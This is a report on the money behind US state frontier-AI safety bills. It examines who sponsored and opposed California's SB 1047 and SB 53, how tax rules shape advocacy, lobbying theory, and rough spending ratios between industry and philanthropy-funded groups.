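# Whether AI safety funders' spending offset industry money on state AI bills

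## The groups, the lobbying rules and three ways a smaller side could win

Between 2024 and 2026, legislators in California, New York, Utah and Illinois considered bills on the safety of the most advanced AI models. The bills cover the companies that train these models, called frontier developers, and define those companies by computing power, training cost or revenue. Broadly, the bills aim to make frontier developers plan for severe harms and disclose how they guard against them. California's legislature passed the first bill, SB 1047, in 2024, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. He signed a narrower successor, SB 53, a year later. New York enacted a weakened RAISE Act at the end of 2025, and Illinois enacted SB 315 in 2026. Utah's HB 286 failed.

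Technology companies, their investors and their trade groups fought most of these bills and had far more money than the non-profits promoting the bills. Those non-profits rely largely on philanthropy, some of it from donors with links to effective altruism, a movement that tries to find the most effective ways of doing good. From late 2025 both camps also spent money on elections. Three of the five bills still became law. Whether philanthropy offset the industry's money, or the laws passed for other reasons, depends partly on who was spending, what the law let them spend money on, and how much lobbying money can achieve.

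### The groups behind the bills

These groups are easiest to identify in California, where committee staff name the outside organisations that propose a bill. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1047* analysis lists the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Encode Justice and Economic Security California Action. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025) lists the Secure AI Project instead of the Action Fund, along with the other two groups.

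The Action Fund is the lobbying arm of the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco research non-profit led by the AI researcher Dan Hendrycks. The fund received its tax determination letter in September 2023, according to InfluenceWatch, a conservative website that profiles advocacy groups, so it was only months old when SB 1047 was introduced in early 2024. Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten and supported the bill, guesses that the center supplied "much-needed technical expertise", which is plausible for a research organisation.

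Encode, formerly Encode Justice, began as a youth group founded by Sneha Revanur. By April 2023 it had given workshops on AI ethics to more than 15,000 students, according to InfluenceWatch's *Encode Justice*, and some of its early work concerned discriminatory algorithms. It has since become a professional advocacy group, and now lists policy staff in Washington and Boston and a director of California policy in Sacramento.

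Economic Security California Action is a progressive economic group, not an effective altruist one. Its particular cause was CalCompute, a public computing cluster that researchers could use without depending on large companies or venture capital. Alexander writes that "some kind of deal" combined the group's wishes and the safety movement's in one bill, but gives no details. CalCompute carried over into SB 53. In the group's *Victory! Governor Signs SB 53* (2025), its director, Teri Olle, gave more space to public access to computing than to catastrophic risk.

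The Secure AI Project is much closer to the movement's centre. Its founder, Nick Beckstead, held a fellowship at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, joined Open Philanthropy in 2014, then ran the Future Fund, a grantmaker that the cryptocurrency exchange FTX financed before its collapse, and later became policy lead at the Center for AI Safety (Beckstead, *About Me*, 2025). The co-sponsor that changed between SB 1047 and SB 53 was therefore replaced by a new organisation from much the same circle of people.

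The donors are more mixed, and it would be a mistake to count all their money as effective altruist money. Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until 2025, is the best-known funder of work on severe AI risks, and most of its money comes from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and Cari Tuna. The Heising-Simons Foundation is a family foundation with wider interests. Encode's *Donate* page lists it alongside the Survival and Flourishing Fund and the Future of Life Institute, which concentrate on large-scale risks, and the Archewell Foundation, which does not. Omidyar Network, eBay founder Pierre Omidyar's philanthropic organisation, was among Encode's earlier funders. It is also a founding partner, along with Ford, MacArthur and Mellon, of Humanity AI, a joint grantmaking effort described in the Ford Foundation's *Humanity AI Announces More Than $18 Million in New Grants*.

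Encode takes no money from corporations, foreign governments or executives of frontier AI companies. It does accept gifts from those companies' ordinary employees, who, in its words, "strongly wish to see their own industry regulated". Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, is harder to classify. It has given money to Public First Action, a group that campaigns for AI safeguards, but the bills would also regulate Anthropic itself. Its spending therefore has to be counted separately from both philanthropy and the industry's opposition.

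### The opponents

Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that invests heavily in technology start-ups, was the most visible opponent of SB 1047. Alexander, who is partisan, describes its campaign as confrontational and dishonest, but adds that other large opponents may have had more influence with politicians. Google, Meta and OpenAI also opposed the bill.

Companies also work through trade groups, which lobby for many firms at once and spare each of them some of the publicity. According to the Assembly committee's analysis of SB 53, the Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress, a technology policy group with industry funding, opposed the bill outright. The California Chamber of Commerce, the Computer & Communications Industry Association and TechNet took a position of "oppose unless amended", a standard way in Sacramento for a lobby to offer to drop its objection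 if the text is changed. The committee's staff cautioned that some groups might not have had time to update their positions after the latest amendments. Because the groups' positions differed and some may have been out of date, a list of opponents is a poor measure of how hard each one fought.

The AI companies were also divided. xAI supported SB 1047, and Anthropic moved towards support after the legislature took up its suggestions. Anthropic also publicly encouraged California to pass SB 53.

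### What each kind of organisation may do

Advocacy groups often operate as a pair of organisations, like the Center for AI Safety and its Action Fund, because of tax law. A 501(c)(3), named after a section of the US tax code, is a charity whose donors can deduct their gifts from taxable income, but in exchange it must limit its lobbying. A charity that opts for the code's numerical test may spend up to 20% of its first $500,000 on lobbying and a declining share of anything above that, up to $1 million a year. Nonpartisan research doesn't count towards the limit, nor does technical advice that a legislative committee requests in writing. A charity may not support or oppose candidates. Baumgartner, Berry and colleagues (2009) observed in *Lobbying and Policy Change* that many charities keep further from politics than the rules require because they fear the tax authorities.

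A 501(c)(4) may lobby without limit for the causes it exists to promote. It may also do some election work, as long as that does not become its main activity. It can keep its donors' names private, but their gifts are not tax-deductible. A super PAC is a political committee that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections if it does not coordinate with candidates, and it must disclose its donors. When a 501(c)(4) gives to a super PAC, the super PAC reports the non-profit as the donor, not the people who gave to the non-profit. Transformer's *AI safety PACs should be more transparent about who’s funding them* criticises Public First Action on these grounds. The group has ties to three PACs, according to Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026).

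A company needs none of these arrangements. It can lobby out of its own revenue, pay dues to trade groups and give directly to super PACs. The rules therefore push philanthropists towards research and technical advice, where charitable money goes furthest, and prevent them from giving that money to candidates. Some of the safety side's reliance on expertise may be due to the tax code as much as to strategy.

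### How an outside group sponsors a bill in California

In California, a bill's "sponsor" is the outside organisation that proposes it, and the legislator who introduces it is called the author. In most other legislatures, "sponsor" means the legislator who introduces the bill. A California sponsor typically brings a draft or a detailed idea to a sympathetic legislator, whose office has the legislature's lawyers put it into proper form. The sponsor then finds witnesses, collects letters of support, negotiates amendments and asks the governor to sign. No statute requires legislators to name the sponsor, but there is a strong norm of doing so, even when the sponsor is a tobacco company.

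Businesses sponsor bills as readily as campaigners do. KQED's *Bills Sponsored in Sacramento by Outside Groups Usually Become Law* counted sponsored bills by searching 20,214 bill analyses from the 2013–14 session for variants of "sponsored by". In another report, KQED described a bill to loosen limits on how many carbon allowances a company could hold. Its author, Assemblyman Ken Cooley, drafted it with representatives of the manufacturing and oil industries, and a manufacturers' association sponsored it.

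The most careful evidence on the practice comes from Kroeger (2022), *Groups as Lawmakers*, a study of California bill analyses from 1993 to 2014. Bills with outside sponsors made up 40% of those introduced by legislators and more than 60% of those that became law. If the second share is taken as 60%, sponsored bills were 2.25 times as likely as other bills to become law, or (60 ÷ 40) ÷ (40 ÷ 60). The advantage remained statistically significant after Kroeger matched sponsored bills with unsponsored ones that were similar on several measured characteristics.

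Matching cannot remove every difference. Groups choose which bills to sponsor and which legislators to approach, and sensible groups avoid bills with no chance of passing. Many sponsored bills also deal with technical matters that few people oppose. SB 1047 had three sponsors and faced organised industry opposition, and an average over two decades of ordinary bills is a weak guide to bills like it. New York, Utah and Illinois also have no equivalent record, and outside groups there may help to write a bill without appearing in any official analysis.

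### If the safety side matched the industry's money

Three explanations could account for the laws that passed. The safety side may have raised enough to match the industry's spending. It may have had less money but made up the difference with expertise, drafting and coalition work. Or it may have benefited from favourable conditions, including public opinion, a divided industry and a willing governor. All three can be partly true, and a win can also be partial. Baumgartner and colleagues scored each side in a dispute by whether it got all, part or none of what it wanted. On that scale, SB 53, which the Assembly committee's staff called "much narrower than its predecessor", is hard to score as a complete victory.

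If money explains the safety side's wins, the two sides should have spent roughly the same amount on the bills that passed, and industry should have spent far more on the ones that failed. The safety side should also win more often as its budget grows. If a law passes even though industry heavily outspent the safety side, that counts against this explanation.

Earlier research gives this explanation only modest support. Baumgartner and colleagues interviewed more than 300 lobbyists and officials about 98 federal issues between 1999 and 2002 and followed each issue for about four years. To avoid studying only famous fights, they sampled from lobbying registrations and asked each lobbyist for the most recent issue they had worked on. The side that spent more on lobbying got its way on 52% of the issues they could compare, and the side that gave more in campaign contributions did so on 47%.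 Neither figure differs reliably from 50%. According to the publisher's summary of their book, *Lobbying and Policy Change*, resources explain less than 5% of success.

That figure can easily mislead when applied to AI. The two sides had similar resources on most of the 98 issues, because wealthy companies often had wealthy opponents, and rich and poor groups often worked together. Money could hardly decide the outcome on those issues. Only 19 issues showed a large imbalance on an index that combined lobbying budgets, campaign gifts, staff, members and other assets. The side that wanted change was much stronger on 12 of them and got change on five. The defenders of existing policy were much stronger on the other seven and kept it in place on six.

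The AI bills look most like those seven. Companies with large budgets were defending the status quo, in which no such law applied to them, against much smaller groups. Seven issues are too few for a firm estimate, but they are a better guide than the average of all 98, and they suggest that the safety side should usually have lost.

The statistical model in the same book points the same way, though less dramatically. With other factors held constant, a move from the 20th to the 80th percentile in relative resources raised defenders' chance of preserving existing policy for two years from 0.76 to 0.94. For challengers, the same move raised the chance of at least a modest change from 0.17 to 0.32, so poorer challengers sometimes succeeded and richer ones still usually failed. After four years, the effect was weaker for defenders and had disappeared for challengers.

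Spending comparisons are also hard to interpret because groups decide how much to spend after considering whether they can win and what their rivals are doing. If companies have already accepted a bill, they will spend little against it, and the two sides' budgets may look level. Those level budgets would be weak evidence of the donors' strength. The federal study also predates super PACs, which emerged in 2010, so it cannot show what happens when either side can spend unlimited sums to defeat a legislator.

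### If expertise made up for fewer dollars

Political scientists have a well-developed theory of how a group could be effective without much money. Researchers have noticed since the 1960s that lobbyists spend most of their time with legislators who already agree with them. *Lobbying as Legislative Subsidy* (Hall and Deardorff, 2006) argues that this makes sense if lobbyists aim to help their allies do more. Older theories, in which contributions buy votes or information changes minds, have trouble explaining the pattern.

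Their model assumes that a legislator cares about many issues but has fixed amounts of time, staff and knowledge, so progress on one issue means less progress on the rest. A lobbyist specializes in a single issue and has spare capacity to work on it. By supplying analysis, draft text and information about other members' intentions, the lobbyist gives the legislator more resources to work on that issue without changing the legislator's preferences.

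Suppose a legislator's office has 100 staff hours and would spend 20 of them on AI. A lobby group then donates ten hours of AI work. If the office keeps to its usual proportions, it shifts eight of its own hours to other issues, so work on AI rises by only two hours. An office that would have spent 60 hours on AI shifts four, and work on AI rises by six. The group therefore gains most by helping its strongest allies. It gains even more if its help works like a matching grant, available only in proportion to the legislator's own effort, because each hour the office spends on AI then achieves more relative to an hour spent on other issues. Most lobbying works this way in practice, since a draft amendment is useless until someone in the office works on it.

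The model predicts that legislators will welcome like-minded public interest groups that have no money or votes to offer, and that help from such groups will increase what those legislators do. Both predictions apply directly to AI safety groups. Citing earlier research by Jeffrey Berry, Hall and Deardorff add that citizen groups tend to have an advantage in credible research and that the press treats their reports more favourably than those of interested companies. Kroeger's results also fit the theory. California legislators carry fewer group-sponsored bills as they gain experience, as one would expect if sponsorship makes up for something newer offices lack.

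If the expertise explanation holds for the state AI bills, the sponsors' work should be visible in the text, and the legislators who carried the bills should have been sympathetic from the start. Effort should matter most in getting a bill introduced, through committee and past technical objections, so the sponsors should succeed mainly at those stages. The explanation is weaker for the governor's decision, because a subsidy helps only someone who already wants the result. It would also be much weaker if the companies or the governor's office supplied the provisions that made the final law acceptable.

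Hall and Deardorff offered a theory of Congress but did not test it on data, either from Congress or from state legislatures. Industry can also use expertise in the way they describe. Companies have engineers, lawyers and former officials, and can subsidise the legislators who agree with them, so expertise favours the safety side only if that side had more or better expertise on this subject, or if legislators trusted it more. Expertise also costs money, because somebody has to pay the staff of a group like Encode before they can draft anything. The main difference from the money explanation is that the safety side would need enough money to keep a few competent organisations at work, rather than enough to match the industry dollar for dollar.

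### If conditions did most of the work

The last explanation is that others had already created the conditions for the safety groups to win. If so, outcomes should track the governor, public opinion and the AI companies' positions more closely than anything the donors did. Similar groups with similar resources should win in one place or year and lose in another.

The federal study's strongest support for this is the effect of the executive. Defenders of existing policy had an estimated 0.88 chance of keeping it for two years when the presidential administration stayed out or sided with them, and a 0.29 chance when the administration wanted change. Challengers had a 0.24 chance of change when the administration did not oppose them and a 0.06 chance when it did. The shift for defenders is about three times the one Baumgartner and colleagues found for money, while the shift for challengers is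 only slightly larger than the one for money. In one of their cases, drug companies with greater resources opposed a plan to let manufacturers produce generic AIDS drugs for Africa without paying licence fees. Congress dropped the plan from a trade bill, but President Clinton put it into effect by executive order.

A governor resembles a president in this respect, and the power to veto gives the governor an important advantage over the legislature. Two California bills, SB 1047 and SB 53, come close to a natural comparison. Senator Scott Wiener carried both, two of the three sponsors were the same, and Governor Newsom vetoed the first and signed the second. But SB 53 required much less of developers, and it followed a report from experts whom Newsom had convened after the veto. Because the governor's willingness to sign, the content of the bill and the drafting work all changed together,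 the comparison cannot cleanly separate their effects.

If majorities in every state favour AI regulation, public opinion may explain why legislators everywhere were willing to try it, but it cannot by itself explain why a bill became law in Illinois and another failed in Utah. Splits among companies could help explain the difference because they vary from bill to bill. A split weakens the claim that a law would destroy the industry, and it gives a cautious governor an industry supporter to point to.

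These conditions also depend partly on the donors. Advocacy groups commission polls, brief journalists and negotiate with companies over amendments, and a company may support a bill because the sponsors gave way on a clause it disliked. Baumgartner and colleagues note that many issues never reach the agenda, and that their own method of studying live disputes misses whatever influence determined which ones did. The safety donors' most important spending could have come years before any of these bills, when they paid for the research and organisations that made catastrophic AI risk a subject on which a state senator might want to legislate. A comparison of lobbying budgets during a single session would not include that spending.

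## How much money each side had for state AI bills

Companies focused on AI and cryptocurrency spent more than $39 million to influence California politics in 2025, according to CalMatters' *Tech giants are spending more than ever to shape California politics* (2026). That was about as much as the oil and gas industry, historically one of the state's largest spenders, spent. No sponsor of an AI safety bill had close to that much money. But the figure is a poor measure of what companies spent against those bills, because most of the money did not go to lobbying and much of the lobbying concerned other subjects.

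### What the $39 million paid for

Meta alone accounted for nearly $30 million. It gave more than $25 million to 44 political committees, including $20 million to one it had created to support state candidates who favour fewer AI regulations. It also gave $5 million to the committee California Leads, as did Google. California Leads still had more than $9.5 million at the end of the year.

Money saved for the 2026 elections could affect a vote in 2025 only as a threat or a promise. Catherine Bracy, whose non-profit TechEquity supports AI regulation, told CalMatters that legislators "see that war chest" and worry that a company will one day spend it against them. That is plausible, particularly since Meta's revenue in 2025 was $201 billion, or about $30 million every 80 minutes. Legislators had good reason to think it could spend far more. But Bracy is an interested party, and spending records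 would not show this kind of fear.

Lobbying made up roughly $9 million of the $39 million, less than a quarter. Meta spent at least $4.6 million, Google more than $3.5 million, Andreessen Horowitz $300,000 and OpenAI about $155,000. Anthropic and the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase spent about $200,000 each. Anthropic's spending should not be counted as opposition money, since the company backed SB 53.

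The total also includes "behested payments", which are donations that a company makes to a non-profit or charity at an elected official's request. Meta made 34 of them in 2025, worth $1,245,000 in total, at the request of Governor Newsom and legislators of both parties. Critics see these payments as a way to build relationships with officials, while Newsom's spokesperson said they do not influence the governor's decisions. Google's only such payment was $10,000 in June 2025, requested by Scott Wiener, the author of SB 53, so it would be odd to count it as money spent against that bill.

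Much of this spending is new. OpenAI first lobbied the state in 2024, when it spent nearly $140,000. Google spent a total of $6.2 million on California lobbying from 2005 to 2023, according to LAist's *Why no one spent more than Google to lobby California officials* (2024). Technology companies still account for only a small part of lobbying in the state. Companies, unions and non-profits together spent $443 million on lobbying the state in 2022 and $484 million in 2023, as CalMatters (2024) calculated from state records, and nearly $420 million in the first nine months of 2024.

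### Why lobbying reports cannot give a figure for one bill

California requires organisations that employ lobbyists to report every quarter, however little they have done, according to the Fair Political Practices Commission's *Lobbying Manual* (2019). They must disclose the total they paid each lobbying firm that quarter, under a rule that the Fair Political Practices Commission (2026) was recently preparing to amend. They also list the bills they worked on but don't have to say how much they spent on each.

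The bills listed in filings can be hard to identify. The California Target Book, a guide to the state's politics, warns that filings give only a bill's number, not its legislative session, and that numbers are reused. A TechEquity filing it reproduces, for January to March 2025, still lists SB 1047, which Newsom had vetoed in September 2024.

Google reported spending more than $10.7 million from July to September 2024, the largest quarterly sum any organisation had reported in a decade. In those months the legislature passed SB 1047, an AI safety bill that Google opposed, and Newsom vetoed it. The dates and the total alone could mislead a reader into concluding that Google spent $10 million to defeat the bill.

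Most of the money went towards opposing two news bills rather than AI bills. The news bills would have made large platforms pay California news publishers, and Senator Steve Glazer, who wrote one of them, estimated that his would raise $500 million a year. According to CalMatters, Google gave $2.75 million to the California Taxpayers Association and $7 million to the Computer & Communications Industry Association, a technology trade group. The two groups spent nearly all of it on advertising against the news bills. Both bills died in August after Google agreed to contribute to a fund for local newsrooms and an AI programme.

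Subtracting the $9.75 million leaves about $950,000, which had to cover more than 30 bills as well as lobbying of the governor's office and several state agencies. Even if Google had spent all of it on SB 1047, the bill would account for less than 9% of the headline figure. Wiener told LAist that Google's lobbying seemed more focused on the news bills and that its effort against SB 1047 in the Capitol "was not a tidal wave of activity". In its 2026 article, CalMatters described the $10 million as money Google spent to defeat AI regulations and a journalism bill, without separating the two.

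In a more recent case, the utility company PG&E reported $2.86 million in lobbying for April to June 2026, while legislators were considering seven bills on data centres. According to San Jose Inside's *Big Tech Spending Big to Battle Data Center Backlash* (2026), the company said less than 5% of this, or under $143,000, concerned data centres. If that is right, the total overstates PG&E's data-centre lobbying more than twentyfold.

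Lobbying totals can also be too low. Wiener said that Google's campaign against SB 1047 was largely online and on social media, and it is unclear how much of such a campaign appears in lobbying reports. The American Innovators Network, a coalition led by Andreessen Horowitz and the start-up incubator Y Combinator, reported only $40,000 in lobbying for the first half of 2025. But it spent more than $50,000 on digital ads about California politics in about three months that summer, according to Lima-Strong (2025), in *Inside the Lobbying Frenzy Over California's AI Companion Bills*.

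The trade groups TechNet and the Chamber of Progress each reported nearly $200,000 in lobbying for the first half of 2025, and the Computer & Communications Industry Association reported $60,000. Some of that money came from companies that also report their own lobbying, so adding the groups' totals to the companies' could count the same money twice.

### What the sponsors had to spend

The sponsors' federal tax returns show more of their resources than lobbying reports do, because the returns include salaries, legal work and fundraising. But the returns cover a group's work nationwide and on every cause, not just state AI bills.

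The Center for AI Safety Action Fund's tax return is the most useful because the group works only on AI. It raised $718,870 in 2023 and paid no outside lobbyists that year, according to Intellispect's *Center For Ai Safety Action Fund Inc*. In 2024, the year of SB 1047, it had four employees, raised $3.58 million and spent $2.39 million, according to the return republished by Siviq, a website that compiles non-profits' tax filings. It spent $501,237 on lobbying fees, $476,914 on legal fees, $765,098 on other outside services and $164 on advertising, although some of the outside services may have been publicity work. The return does not separate lobbying in Sacramento from lobbying in Washington.

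The fund also finished 2024 with nearly $1.9 million in cash. This is some evidence against the idea that a shortage of money held back the campaign for SB 1047, unless the largest gifts arrived after the veto. The public copy of the return omits the donors' names and the size of their gifts, so readers can't tell from it whether they did.

Economic Security California Action is an affiliate of a national group, Economic Security Project Action, which spent $3.61 million in 2024. Only $40,000 of that went to outside lobbyists, according to its return on Siviq. The national group spent $1.82 million on campaigns, which covered child tax credits in several states as well as SB 1047. It also made nearly $1 million in grants, much of it to groups on the other side of the country. CalMatters' *Economic Security Project Action*, a page in the newsroom's legislative database, records positions on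 30 California bills, some on subjects unrelated to frontier AI, such as unemployment insurance and grocery stores' property covenants.

The records for the other two sponsors are less complete. The Secure AI Project raised $195,025 in 2024 and spent nothing, according to Siviq's *Secure AI Project*, so it paid for its work on SB 53 in 2025. Encode received $125,000 in 2024 from Hopelab, part of Omidyar Network's group of organisations, and $100,000 from the Heising-Simons Foundation. Those figures come from the Washington Examiner's *Organizations with strong ties to the Left influenced AI policy*, which is hostile but relies on tax documents. Encode may have received more, and some of its money goes to federal work. U.S. Senate records show it lobbied on defence legislation in 2025.

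Much larger sums went to research. Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving, and its partner foundation Good Ventures had given about $10 million to the Center for AI Safety by mid-2024. One Good Ventures grant accounted for $5.16 million of this, according to Cause IQ, which tracks non-profits' finances. The money went to the research charity, which may lobby only within limits. It probably helped the Action Fund indirectly, by paying for the expertise and reputation that made the center credible. But counting the $10 million as a lobbying budget would be misleading, as would counting Google's news campaign as a campaign against SB 1047.

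### The ratio between the sides

A strict count includes only 2024 lobbying payments by SB 1047's sponsors and by three companies that opposed it. Google spent about $522,000 in the first half of the year and $11.22 million through the third quarter. Meta spent nearly $366,000 in the third quarter, and OpenAI spent nearly $140,000 over the year. The three companies' total is about $11.73 million, or $1.98 million without the $9.75 million Google spent on the news fight. On the sponsors' side, the Action Fund and Economic Security Project Action paid a total of $541,237 in lobbying fees.

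The generous count includes almost anything either side could have used for politics. The industry total is $38.35 million, which is the $39 million for 2025 minus Anthropic's $200,000 and about $450,000 from Coinbase, a company with little stake in AI safety bills. The safety total is $6.42 million, which includes everything the Action Fund and Economic Security Project Action spent in 2024, the Secure AI Project's income, and the two known gifts to Encode.

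An even more generous count would include Economic Security Project, the charity affiliated with Economic Security Project Action. The charity spent $10.2 million in 2024, according to ProPublica's *Economic Security Project Inc*. Adding that spending brings the safety side's total to $16.14 million, after subtracting a $482,279 grant between the two groups that would otherwise be counted twice.

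| Count | Industry | Safety side | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 lobbying, with Google's money for the news fight | $11.73 million | $0.54 million | 22 to 1 |
| Strict: 2024 lobbying, without that money | $1.98 million | $0.54 million | 3.7 to 1 |
| Generous: all political spending in 2025 against the sponsors' resources in 2024 | $38.35 million | $6.42 million | 6 to 1 |
| The same, with the affiliated charity | $38.35 million | $16.14 million | 2.4 to 1 |

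The strict ratio is probably too low. It leaves out Andreessen Horowitz, the trade groups and parts of the year for Google and Meta, and it counts the sponsors' federal lobbying, which did nothing for a California bill. If TechNet, the Chamber of Progress and the Computer & Communications Industry Association had lobbied in 2024 at the rate they reported for early 2025, the ratio would rise to a little over 5 to 1. However, the ratio also leaves out Encode and the sponsors' own staff, who did much of the work, and including them would lower it.

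The generous ratios have a different weakness, which is that they compare a company's election fund with, among other things, a charity's work on tax credits. They still give an upper bound on the safety side's resources. Even with the entire $10 million in research grants added to the last row, industry would be ahead by about 1.5 to 1. The records therefore do not support the idea that philanthropy matched the companies in California in these years. They support an estimate that industry had perhaps four to six times as much money. That is a large advantage, but far smaller than the 72 to 1 that results from dividing $39 million by the sponsors' lobbying fees.

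Google, Meta and OpenAI spent about $8.3 million on California lobbying in 2025, roughly four times their strict figure for 2024. Part of the increase reflects quarters missing from the 2024 data, and some of the money went on other issues, such as chatbots for children and data centres. Even so, these companies almost certainly spent more on lobbying outside the news fight in 2025, when SB 53 became law, than in 2024, when Newsom vetoed SB 1047. If money had been decisive, the veto should have come in 2025 rather than 2024.

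### Whether donors gave too little to advocacy

Some people in the AI safety movement thought its donors were not trying to compete. The best-known complaint came from Jason Green-Lowe, executive director of the Center for AI Policy, which lobbied Congress for strong AI safety legislation. In 2025 Green-Lowe announced that traditional donors had declined to keep funding the group and that it would have to close unless it got new money within 30 days, and it did close.

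In a series of posts summarised in *An Activist View of AI Governance*, Green-Lowe estimated that the movement had three AI governance researchers for every advocate. He thought this was backwards, because AI developers' bad incentives were already well understood and the remaining work was to change them through politics. He blamed the imbalance partly on funders who hired mostly academic researchers and used informal methods to judge grants.

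*And the need for more AIS advocacy work*, by a former colleague, puts the ratio higher, closer to five to one, and advocacy's share of all AI safety funding below 3%. Both estimates come from insiders who had just lost, or were about to lose, an organisation for lack of money. But they are consistent with the tax returns, which show that the Center for AI Safety's research grants were several times the Action Fund's total spending in the year of the Fund's largest campaign.

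Most of what is known about the funders' reasons comes from the same former colleague. Some donors feared that advocacy could backfire by making AI safety a partisan issue or by locking a bad policy into law. Others thought a weak group might use up congressional attention that a better group needed. People familiar with the funding decisions said the center's own mistakes mattered more than any prejudice against advocacy. It had hired too quickly, and two founding members had left after disagreements about strategy. The Survival and Flourishing Fund supported the center, and no funder seems to have rejected it without at least a brief evaluation.

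Open Philanthropy's earlier public statements were similarly cautious. Green-Lowe's *Shift Resources to Advocacy Now* cites Luke Muehlhauser, who worked on AI governance at Open Philanthropy. In 2021 Muehlhauser saw no consensus even on whether speeding up AI development was good or bad. By 2023 he was willing to name some policies that he "tentatively" thought would help. Green-Lowe replied that there was already enough evidence of danger to justify some regulation, so tentativeness was no longer appropriate.

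One reader of that post thought that trying to solve the technical problems of AI safety was more promising than trying to outlobby an industry about to raise hundreds of billions of dollars. That reader changed their mind after Green-Lowe explained that he wanted to move money from policy research, not technical research. Another reader argued that advocates had already created Republican opposition simply by succeeding with the Biden administration. Green-Lowe agreed that one-party advocacy was risky and said advocates should insist on sponsors from both parties.

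The Center for AI Policy's closure is only limited evidence about state bills, because the center worked on Congress and wanted a licensing system for advanced AI, a far more ambitious goal than SB 53. The same donors could reasonably have turned it down and still backed the Secure AI Project, which asked for less and worked in state legislatures. Tax law also plays a part, since many foundations and donor-advised funds, which are accounts that hold money already set aside for charity, can't give to a 501(c)(4) at all. The center's former employee estimates that this rules out about 38% of American giving.

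Coefficient Giving has since shown more interest in policy. Its *Request for Proposals* on AI governance, which closed in January 2026, covered policy and law as well as research, and the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* reported that Coefficient Giving was hiring for US AI policy jobs in Washington. But the big increase was in election money. Public First Action said it had raised $80 million by June 2026, of which $20 million came from Anthropic, according to Axios. The remaining $60 million was ten times what the Action Fund and Economic Security Project Action together spent in 2024.

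## California's SB 1047, passed by the legislature and vetoed in 2024

The safety groups had nothing like that election money when they took up SB 1047 in 2024, only three modest organisations and a state senator who already shared their concern. California's legislature still passed the bill by wide margins, and Governor Newsom then vetoed it. The claim that expertise and coalition work won over the legislature is better supported than the claim that rich donors' ties to the governor decided the veto.

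### What the bill would have required

SB 1047 covered only AI models that cost more than $100 million in computing power to train and versions of those models that another company had spent at least $10 million adapting. No existing model qualified in August 2024, according to 80,000 Hours, a careers group with ties to effective altruism that interviewed one of the bill's sponsors that month.

Before training such a model, a developer would have had to write a safety and security protocol and be able to shut down every copy under its control. It could not have released the model if there was an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", which meant mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage from, for example, a cyberattack on critical infrastructure. From 2026 the developer would have needed an independent audit every year. It would also have had to report safety incidents to the state's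 Attorney General, who could sue. The legislature's digest of the final bill also describes protections for whistleblowers, identity checks on customers renting very large amounts of computing power, and a Board of Frontier Models that would approve changes to the bill's thresholds.

Much of this was familiar to the companies, which had already made voluntary promises to the White House and at a summit in Seoul to test for severe risks. Nathan Calvin, then senior policy counsel at the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, told 80,000 Hours that the bill turned those promises into law. He called it modest because it did not include licensing, strict liability or government testing of models. Legislative staff similarly wrote in the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024) that the bill's requirements "are not onerous".

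### What each sponsor supplied

Senator Scott Wiener seems to have become interested in AI risk through conversation rather than lobbying. In 2023 he attended "A.I. salons" in San Francisco, where researchers, entrepreneurs and activists discussed the technology's future, according to a New York Times report that Astral Codex Ten quotes. That September he introduced SB 294, an "intent bill" that stated aims without detailed rules, and then looked for organisations to help him work out the details. He introduced SB 1047 on 7 February 2024, according to the Wikipedia article *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*.

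This sequence is close to what Hall and Deardorff's theory of legislative subsidy predicts. Wiener had the goal but not the technical staff, and the sponsors, in Calvin's words, put "additional technical meat on the bones". On a May 2024 podcast quoted by Pirate Wires, Calvin said that the Center for AI Safety created the Action Fund, one of the sponsors, partly because Wiener and other policymakers kept asking for help that a charity could not easily give. Safety donors may have had an earlier influence by supporting the circle Wiener met in San Francisco, but none of these accounts traces the salons to a grant.

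How much of the bill the center wrote is a matter of dispute. Pirate Wires, a technology publication hostile to the bill, reported that the Action Fund wrote it "in all but name". Calvin said the fund gave technical advice and that Wiener and his staff "made the final call". Both versions are self-serving, since opponents wanted the bill to look like the work of an effective altruist lobby and the sponsors wanted it to look like the senator's own. (Pirate Wires also alleged a conflict of interest over Gray Swan, an AI safety company that the center's director, Dan Hendrycks, had co-founded.)

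The amendments are better evidence than either account. Early versions let a developer avoid most of the bill's duties by determining, before training, that a model would not be dangerous. The California Chamber of Commerce objected that nobody can test a model that does not exist yet. The Assembly committee's staff agreed that this was confusing, but they abolished the exemption, which the Chamber can't have wanted, because every developer of a covered model would then have to assess its risks.

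The same staff found a loophole that would have let a developer copy its own model onto different hardware and treat the copy as exempt. They also noticed that the bill's instruction to developers to "refrain" from releasing dangerous models arguably fell short of a ban. They made outside audits mandatory from 2028, later changed to 2026, and added the board. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chaired the committee, helped strengthen the whistleblower protections after current and former employees of AI companies published a letter asking for them, according to The Markup's *Why Silicon Valley Is Trying So Hard to Kill This AI Bill*. The Action Fund's expertise was therefore important at the start, but by the summer the committee's staff were contributing a good deal of their own, and an industry lobby had found a real defect in the bill.

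Economic Security California Action contributed CalCompute, the public computing cluster, to the bill. It also argued to the Senate Judiciary Committee that Amazon, Google and Microsoft controlled access to both computing power and large models, which put start-ups at a disadvantage. Early versions of the bill therefore also required developers and cloud companies to publish their prices and not to discriminate between customers.

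CalCompute, the computing cluster proposed in the bill, probably made SB 1047 more appealing. The Chamber of Progress, which opposed the bill, praised that part of it. In April the text directed the state's Department of Technology to create the cluster. The final version only set up a consortium to design a framework for it, and even that depended on the legislature providing money in a later budget.

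Encode sought support from outside the AI world. According to the policy writer Dean Ball, quoted in Astral Codex Ten, it recruited more than 100 members of SAG-AFTRA, the screen actors' union. Ball complained that these actors knew little about catastrophic risk, that some dismissed it, and that they backed the bill because they disliked AI. Scott Alexander likewise thought the union's letter to Newsom was mainly about AI copying its members' voices and taking their jobs. If so, Encode had found influential allies who wanted the same bill for different reasons, which is the aim of coalition work. The Service Employees International Union, one of the largest unions in the country, also supported the bill.

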